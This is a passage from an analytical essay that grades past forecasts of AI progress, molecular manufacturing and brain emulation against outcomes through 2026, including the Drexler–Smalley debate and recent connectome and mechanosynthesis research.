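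The superforecasters' training helps explain this. Most had earned the title by forecasting world politics a few months ahead. Governments usually survive another quarter and most threatened wars don't start, so forecasters who predict little change score well. This habit still worked across the 38 tournament questions as a whole, where individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

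Both rules need a quantity that changes slowly or steadily, and scores in mathematics had just stopped doing so. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark for June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* reports that they expected about 13% and that the actual score was 50%. There had been almost no progress in the years before that jump. Developers then kept improving one general method, which removed several obstacles to an Olympiad medal together. Because the medal had seemed to need several further breakthroughs, a careful forecaster who gave each one a modest probability and multiplied them would have reached a very small number.

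Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not too cautious in every field. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, so their forecasts were closer on climate technology and further off on AI. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

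The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. A more direct test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

Forecasters with fresher data and a shorter horizon have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, predicted results for the end of 2025. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on a hacking test (62% forecast,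 82% actual). People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The forecasts were made only a year before the results, so they show that AI progress is fairly predictable in the near term but are little evidence of how well anyone can predict 2040.

### Scenarios that their own writers graded

Unlike surveys, which collect separate numerical estimates, *What 2026 Looks Like* presents its forecast as a year-by-year story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote it in August 2021, and Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. More than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo described a boom in chatbots, training runs costing over $100 million, and American limits on China's access to chips. He also predicted that developers would let models write "notes to self"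 before answering and would then organise several models into what he called bureaucracies. These are close to the reasoning models and teams of agents that companies now sell.

Kokotajlo says he reached these forecasts by asking what the obvious next step was from each existing technology. This worked less well for predicting what people would do with the technology. He expected AI propaganda to split the Internet into separate political camps by 2026, each with its own technology, but it did not. He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did, and the chip shortage to ease in 2024. He thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mainly used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

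In the interview Kokotajlo denies that he expects too much of the physical world and points out that he predicted no self-driving cars. That example doesn't help his record, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in five American cities in 2025. He underestimated progress on cars while being too hopeful about factories. The interview also can't replace a full count, because he and Collier chose which passages to discuss. It still leaves little doubt that he foresaw the main technical developments, in roughly the right order, five years ahead.

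He and colleagues published his next scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is easier to grade because it gives numbers for particular months, and it ends with superhuman AI. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a step predicted for 20 months after the scenario's start would come after about 31 months. The group judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

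The 65% average combines very different results. The best score on a standard programming test rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, not the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. The group calculated the 65% by first averaging within categories such as computing power and revenue. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally raises the average to 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

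In mid-2026 the group raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the increase may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed programming score. They acknowledged other failures, including that they saw no sign of China merging its AI projects, which the scenario has happening by mid-2026. If progress continues at 75% of the predicted pace, they expect a company to reach the "automated coder" in mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful for writing code that the company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. The scenario's most dramatic claims depend on this forecast, and none of the predictions graded so far tests it.

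A longer record comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded since 2018 came true (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Giving half marks to the partly right ones raises the score to 57%. Through the 2024 edition, predictions about companies and products scored 75%, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. Many of the failed predictions came true after their deadline. For example, a 2018 forecast that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China failed in 2019 but described American policy by 2022.

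A score near 50% can be respectable when the events are unusual, as many of these were (one was the collapse of a particular takeover). But the writers gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Ajeya Cotra gave probabilities for her 2026 forecasts. In January she named two tasks for each of five kinds of activity, one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance.

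If Cotra was well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. She published an interim score in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She judged that AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game, and looked close to making a four-minute film with a coherent plot. She was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI was nowhere near planning a wedding for a hundred guests.

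One of the harder tasks, to which Cotra gave a 20% chance, was to write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In August, she thought AI had done the mathematics, but critics doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in computer science, so AI has now completed the task. Cotra concluded in August that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, though the number of tasks completed is close to what her probabilities implied. She asked two AI models to do much of the scoring and sometimes overruled them, so her judgments are worth checking independently.

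### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Few sceptics attach dates to their predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to report on them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judges that they have held up well and that he was on the whole a little too optimistic.

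Rodney Brooks's forecasts about machines in the physical world have been right so far. In 2018 he wrote that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026, and he had seen none by January 2026. He expected no robot that could help old people wash, dress and get out of bed before 2028, and even single-purpose versions barely exist. He also wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%. Companies had promised much more in all these fields.

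"No earlier than" forecasts have the same advantage as Caplan's bets against extreme claims, because they succeed whenever nothing happens. They can fail only if progress is fast, so the hardest tests of Brooks's forecasts are in fields that advanced quickly. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo has offered one for several years. Brooks puts this in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but are not what companies promised. He does so because Waymo's staff send instructions to stuck cars, and paid helpers go out to close doors that passengers leave open.

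The objection describes a real drawback. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic lights, and Waymo couldn't promptly answer all their requests for human confirmation. But Brooks does not apply the objection consistently. His latest edition, Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts services like Waymo's in judging his forecast that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He expects to be right even on that looser test, and he probably will be, but his forecast for 2032 has failed by the same test.

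He also grades himself generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing and credits himself with the date, while admitting that he had no idea what it would be. But large language models are deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear. He had predicted that the field would have to move on from deep learning, which it has not yet done.

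In the summer of 2026 Brooks marked seven more predictions as settled, some before their dates, leaving 19 open. Most of the predictions settled in his favour so far concern things that have to work in streets, homes or space. His doubts about language models have held up much less well. In January 2026 he wrote that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer instead of answering the question. Computer-checked proofs from that year show that a model's output can be correct as well as plausible, at least where a program can check it.

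### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's date

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. Kurzweil has said since 1999 that machines will reach human level by 2029. Both 2029 and 2030 were some thirty years earlier than the typical researcher's estimate in the first survey by Grace and her colleagues, in 2016.

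The case that these forecasts will prove roughly right is much stronger than it was a year ago. In mathematics, AI now solves problems that the best specialists had failed to solve for decades. In METR's tests, leading models usually match or beat skilled people at programming and optimisation tasks with clear goals. The world of 2026 also looks nothing like the stagnant one that Vinge described as the outcome if he was wrong.

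Neither forecast has come true yet. Vinge's event requires an intelligence that surpasses people in general, since it is supposed to take over from them in driving progress. A model that can prove a famous conjecture but can't reliably organise a wedding doesn't meet that description. In February 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results, Metaculus users gave artificial general intelligence a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. On those figures, both men are more likely to be a few years early than right, although they would still have been far closer than the researchers of 2016.

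Whether Kurzweil's narrower forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, comes true depends on the test's rules. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at once. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human character, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time. Nobody has yet run the test specified in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, which calls for two-hour interviews that give a suspicious expert far more time to find a weakness.

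Anyone who holds Vinge and Kurzweil to their dates should do the same with today's bolder forecasters. Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence would arrive by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

### What AI can do and what it has changed

Economic forecasts have shown a different pattern. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey were unusually enthusiastic about AI, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this revenue had grown almost fivefold in a year.

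The same people expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Measures of the whole economy show much less change than the revenue figures. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Many things affect productivity, so AI may have had some effect, but there has been no sudden leap in national productivity so far.

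In programming, a large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. These figures would be consistent if writing code took 36% of the time spent on a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing took the rest. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a release would take 77% as long as before, so the team could produce 30% more of them. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 56%.

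Brooks argues that new research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each move at their own speed, and that people go wrong by assuming they move together. He and Kokotajlo agree on this more than their reputations suggest. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in 2026, but AI has no effect on economic growth. He underestimated the number of users, which has passed a billion. He was nearly right about growth, although spending on data centres has since become large enough to raise American output by itself. AI has not yet made most other businesses noticeably more productive.

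## Engineering studies of molecular manufacturing and brain emulation

Nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system or a brain emulation, so unlike with AI, there are no test scores or sales figures to extrapolate from or to check forecasts against. The most careful advocates of both technologies relied on design studies, which work out from known physics what a machine could do. A good design study can support the claim that a machine is possible, but not a claim about when it will be built.

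### Drexler's method

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. He designs a machine that nobody can yet make, checks its parts against known physics, and assumes worse performance than he expects. If the machine would still work, a machine at least that good is possible. The method doesn't require him to explain how to build the machine.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) centres on the assembler, a computer-directed robot arm of molecular size. The arm would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object under construction, so that the two bonded. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. Assemblers could also make more assemblers, but he wrote that they couldn't make everything that could exist.

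One of the book's calculations, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, illustrates the method. Drexler adds up the atoms in a machine that copies itself, including about 100 million for a simple computer, and gets less than 150 million. He assumes a billion to leave a margin for error. Working at a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours would allow 36 doublings, turning one machine into almost 69 billion.

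If the machine needed ten billion atoms, it would still copy itself in less than three hours, so the conclusion holds even if the parts list is far off. But it assumes that the arm rarely puts atoms in the wrong place and that somebody has already made the first machine.

Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. By then, according to Foresight Institute's *Part I*, he had replaced the swarms of microscopic assemblers with a desktop factory about as big as a microwave oven, which would turn pure chemicals into products made of diamond and sapphire. According to Open Philanthropy, he calculated that each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) and perform more than a million operations per second. The factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than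 three hours.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each device placed a million atoms per second, the factory would need about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once. People could never make that many one at a time, so the design depends on factories that build parts for more factories.

### Forecasts with and without dates

*Engines of Creation* also describes a route to the assembler. Biochemists would learn to design proteins, engineers would use protein machines to build the first assemblers, and those would build better ones. In 1986 nobody could predict how a long natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that this didn't matter much because engineers could design new proteins that folded predictably, and he was right about protein design. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry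 for protein design. But no one has yet used designed proteins to build an assembler.

The book is vague about dates. Drexler expected assemblers within the next century and guessed that machines able to repair and revive frozen patients would take three to ten decades, or until sometime between 2016 and 2086. In *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a later popular book, he and two co-authors call the timetable unpredictable. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has put the chapter online.

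Drexler was less careful when people pressed him. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked what might exist by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got as much support as biotechnology had. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He still gave a date, saying that major, large-scale applications within fifteen years, by 2007, would not surprise him. His first answer was sounder, although the forecast was not properly tested because the support never came.

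Kurzweil set dates for the technology Drexler had designed. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (December 2003), he forecast full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s, while acknowledging that nobody had fully specified the design of an assembler. Two years later he expected "full molecular nanotechnology" by about 2025, a date he missed by a wide margin.

The economist Robin Hanson estimated much slower progress in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years. These are only guesses, but Hanson at least considered how much progress people had already made.

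### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the buckyball, a hollow molecule of sixty carbon atoms. He campaigned for nanotechnology and credited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in it. But in 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that the assembler was physically impossible. Drexler replied with an open letter, and the two men then exchanged letters in a chemistry magazine. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that exchange.

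Smalley's "fat fingers" argument was that a dozen or so neighbouring atoms influence how two atoms bond. He thought an assembler would need a finger to control each of them, and that the fingers wouldn't all fit because they would also be made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" argument was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to one another. Smalley took this as a concession and argued that a larger building block has more atoms to control and so needs even more fingers. That reply is weak, because chemists carry out reactions every day without holding each atom separately, and nobody had explained why bringing the molecules together mechanically would require it.

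The worry about stickiness is more serious. When the tool pulls away, the weakest bond is likely to break, which may not be the one the designer intended. The tool might fail to release what it carries, or tear a piece out of the object it is building. A designer can solve this only by finding a tool and a surface whose bonds break in the right order.

Smalley then turned to enzymes, the proteins that speed up and steer reactions in living cells. Drexler had cited them as an example of precise chemistry done without fingers. Smalley asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that life has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind if he meant enzymes that work without water.

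Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would instead bring molecules together in a vacuum. Keeping reactants apart until they are needed would prevent most unwanted reactions, and holding them at the right angle would let them collide over a trillion times a second. He added that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from vapours. This answers part of Smalley's objection, since much industrial chemistry needs neither enzymes nor water, but it doesn't show that a mechanical arm can control such reactions atom by atom.

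Smalley made his best argument in his final letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had written that if some conditions give the wrong product, the designer must choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

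Neither Drexler nor Smalley could settle this by calculation, because it depends on how many suitable reactions exist. Drexler predicted that, with well-chosen reactants, the steps would be as reliable as switching in a digital computer. Smalley gave no numbers. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children with stories of self-replicating robots, which has no bearing on the chemistry.

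Drexler had closed his open letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

### Heat, water and surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells prove sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, but he thinks Drexler learned the wrong lesson from them. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he argues that machinery in the warm, wet interior of a cell works on principles that have no counterpart in ordinary engineering.

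Heat makes small objects jiggle constantly, which physicists call Brownian motion. An arm that must place an atom to within a fraction of a nanometre therefore has to be stiff. Its tip typically strays from its resting position by

√(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. It would be off by as much as 0.1 nanometres in a given direction about once in a million tries. Doubling the stiffness reduces that to less than once in a hundred billion. If the arm were a hundred times floppier, it would typically stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond.

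This is why Drexler chose diamond-like materials, and it is a good answer to the objection that heat makes precise placement impossible. But stiffness doesn't solve all six of the practical challenges Jones listed in 2005, which included friction, the difficulty of getting raw materials into a vacuum chamber without letting in stray molecules, and the tendency of surface atoms to rearrange themselves. A gear, for example, may not keep the shape it was designed to have. Jones saw little progress on any of the six in the following twenty years.

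Water causes different problems. For something as small as a bacterium, it is so thick that momentum hardly matters. The physicist Edward Purcell calculated in 1977 that a bacterium that stopped swimming would coast for less than the width of an atom. Surfaces also attract each other strongly at this scale, so small parts tend to stick together. Cells exploit these conditions. Their proteins move about at random until matching parts bind, and many of their machines work by changing shape.

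Jones's critique is much more damaging to Kurzweil's medical forecasts than to Drexler's factory. Drexler can reply that a sealed factory in a vacuum contains no water. Kurzweil can't say the same of the robots he wants to send through the bloodstream to repair cells and record the state of the brain. They would have to work in a warm, salty fluid full of proteins that stick to foreign surfaces.

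### The verdict of 2006

The National Research Council examined the dispute in 2006 at the request of Congress. Open Philanthropy reports that the council spent four pages on it and identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. The council still declined to rely on them, concluding that the range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of molecular factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

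*Nanosystems* calculates those same quantities. The council said the work was hard to evaluate because it was neither science, which looks for new knowledge, nor conventional engineering, which designs things people can build more or less immediately. It recommended funding experiments to connect Drexler's models with laboratory results. The absence of a refutation in four pages is weak evidence that the designs would work, but the council was right that only experiments could supply the missing error rates.

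### What laboratories can do in 2026

In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface by mechanical positioning. In 1999 the Yale researcher Mark Reed had said in MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* that no experiment had verified any of Drexler's ideas, but this is no longer true.

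The experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They move a flat silicon chip over a surface where tall, upright molecules act as the tips. Chemists made these molecules, so they know where every atom is.

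Each molecule has three legs and a rigid cage, with a pair of carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a protective cap. To place a carbon pair, the team proceeds as follows:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the hydrogen-coated chip with a voltage pulse, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They knock the iodine off the molecule, so that its carbon pair becomes reactive too.
3. They line up the molecule with the target, switch off the voltage, and bring the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
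4. They pull the chip away. The bond between the carbon pair and the molecule's cage breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip.

The first transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and added new pairs on top of existing ones to make four-carbon chains. Making two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. All four would therefore succeed in about 70% of runs.

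These results answer part of Smalley's objection. The tools work without enzymes, water or a separate finger for each atom, and they release what they carry. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) quotes Damian Allis, a co-author who spent 22 years on the theory, as hoping that the controversy over feasibility may have ended.

The companion paper shows that Smalley's worry about stickiness was reasonable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen coating. The tool left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. On the hydrogen-coated chip, it pulled out a silicon atom at most once in 351 attempts.

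The team then made use of the unwanted reaction. They swapped the germanium atom that held the carbon pair for a carbon atom, which forms a stronger bond, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 at 77 kelvin (−196°C) and 63 at 4 kelvin (−269°C). Drexler had proposed choosing different reactants and surroundings, and that approach worked here. Smalley's short list has grown, but it still contains only a few reactions on one material.

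The experiments also support the council's caution about calculation. The calculated strengths of the tool's bond to the carbon pair and the new bond to the silicon are within about 1% of each other, so the team had to run the experiment to find out which bond would break.

Blue and colleagues also observed the kind of surface problem that concerned Jones. When they removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps rearranged into a new structure. The carbon patterns on the hydrogen-coated chip, however, lasted for days to weeks without visible change, though this was at 4 kelvin.

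An assembler is still very far away. The team uses each molecular tool for only one transfer, and people do the positioning with a large microscope, whereas Drexler's design uses a molecular arm. At a 93% success rate per step, a run of 1,000 steps would almost never finish without a mistake. Errors need not ruin the object, because the team can inspect the result after every step and has removed some stray silicon atoms. But inspecting and repairing each step would be far too slow for a factory that has to place 5 × 10^25 atoms in three hours. The transfer of carbon is perhaps at technology readiness level 3, an experimental proof of concept, while the factory as a whole is still only a design on paper.

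### Was it money or difficulty?

Drexler and his supporters blame the delay on hostile scientists, Smalley above all, who they say steered money towards ordinary materials research. The money did go elsewhere. Open Philanthropy found that the US government's 2015 budget gave more than $1.5 billion to nanotechnology, with no focused effort on molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute, the best-known organisation promoting molecular manufacturing, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. Supporters had published a technology roadmap in 2007, according to the Foresight Institute's *A bird's-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology*, but no large programme followed.

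Jones doesn't believe politics was the main cause. Scientists can greatly advance their careers by proving a Nobel laureate wrong, and American disputes didn't constrain scientists in other countries. He asks why China hasn't developed molecular manufacturing if it is easy. He thinks Drexler underestimated the practical difficulties and perhaps chose the wrong design.

Other routes to molecular machinery did advance. Ned Seeman founded a field in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes, and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular motors. The fatty particles that carry the messenger RNA in Covid vaccines also assemble themselves. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who once believed in Drexler's vision, wrote in the July 2026 update of his web page *Nanotechnology* (1995) that even people Drexler inspired ended up with technology much wetter and more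 chemical than he had imagined. Shalizi still recommends *Engines of Creation* and thinks real nanotechnology might have come later without it.

These successes show that money and talent could produce molecular technology, but not what the same money would have done for Drexler's design. The Ottawa company comes closest to a test of that. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government paid for the work, and the team of more than forty included Freitas and Merkle, two of Drexler's best-known allies. With that support, they did something Smalley had thought nearly hopeless. Earlier funding would quite likely have produced such results years ago.

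Yet a well-funded team of believers has so far built only a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. Lack of money may explain why the first demonstrations came in 2025 and 2026 instead of, say, 2010. But the difficulty of the design explains why the desktop factory Kurzweil predicted did not exist in 2025 better than lack of money does, because most of the steps between those demonstrations and such a factory are still unsolved.

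### Scan, interpret, simulate

The main design study for brain emulation is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler had also considered a machine that nobody could build, but Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on what was missing and divided the task into three steps.

The first is to scan a preserved brain. A machine would cut it into thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the images would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres within each slice and 50 nanometres from one slice to the next, enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

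Software must then trace each fibre through the images, slice by slice, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It must also work out how each part behaves. A synapse, for example, may excite or inhibit the next neuron, strongly or weakly, and its strength may change with experience. A simulation needs all these values, but images of a dead brain show them only indirectly.

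The final step is to run the simulation on a computer, together with a simulated body and surroundings so that the brain has something to sense and control. The computing power this takes depends on how much biological detail affects thought. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it for a human brain running in real time, and also the year in which a million dollars would buy a big enough computer:

| What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Affordable from |
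|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send pulses through connections of fixed types | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| The chemistry of metabolism as well | 10^25 | 2044 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

Most participants in a workshop that preceded the roadmap thought that one of the first three rows would be enough. Those rows span a factor of ten million in computing power, or 25 years in the affordability dates. The estimate for 2019 was too hopeful, since Frontier, the first supercomputer to exceed 10^18 operations per second on the standard test, began operating in 2022 and cost about $600 million. But now that such computers exist, anyone who could fill in the equations for the simplest model could try to run it.

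The last column covers only the computer, so Sandberg and Bostrom didn't offer it as a forecast of when emulation would arrive. They thought microscopes needed modest improvement and computers would improve anyway, but scanning and image analysis needed much more automation. They also called for a research push on using what a scan can show to infer how neurons and synapses function.

### Markram's ten years

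The neuroscientist Henry Markram was much bolder. He led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was building a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat brain. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that it was possible to build a human brain and that his team could do it in ten years.

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two large research programmes, with a planned budget of €1.19 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its management and narrow aims. Many thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate a whole one. After a mediator's report in 2015, the project replaced its leadership, and Markram lost control of it.

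The project ended in 2023 after costing about €607 million, and its researchers had not simulated a human brain in the sense that Markram promised. They did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing service for neuroscience, and two large computers with chips modelled on neurons. They also developed personalised brain models that may help surgeons locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures.

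The Blue Brain team's best-known result, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, with some 37 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, almost three million times as many. The team measured a sample of neurons and used statistical rules to fill in the rest, rather than copying the wiring of any particular rat. The simulation can help researchers study how such tissue behaves in general, but it could not preserve what one animal had learned.

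The project received about half the planned money and its new leaders changed its goals, which Markram could cite in his defence. More money would have bought larger simulations, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a simulated human brain by 2019, when nobody had scanned even a cubic centimetre of one at the resolution the roadmap specifies.

### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Any modern laptop can simulate 302 simple neurons. Volunteers founded the OpenWorm project in 2011 to build a complete digital worm, but as of 2026, nobody has built one that behaves like the real animal across its normal range of activities.

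The map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect distant cells without a synapse. A wiring diagram leaves these signals out.

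In 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and their colleagues built one of the most detailed worm models. It includes 136 neurons, a body and simulated surroundings, in which the worm wriggles towards food. The team adjusted the connections between neurons until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it isn't the same as predicting the worm's behaviour from a scan alone.

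Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A year later another team mapped the whole central nervous system of a male, with about 166,000 neurons. AI did most of the tracing in both projects, and people corrected its mistakes.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from the female's connectome. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties and inferred from the images whether each one excites or inhibits its neighbours. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity reached the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as in a living fly. The team also predicted the roles of other neurons in feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions.

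This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map can reveal a good deal about behaviour. But a reflex that runs from taste to mouth is an easy case, and the model leaves out learning, hunger and the slow chemical signals that change a fly's mood. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed. Engineers had linked certain brain signals by hand to separately developed movement programs, so the brain model did not produce all the behaviour in the video.

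For the mouse, even the scan is at an early stage. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of its brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare a neuron's connections with its activity. The interpretation step needs this kind of data.

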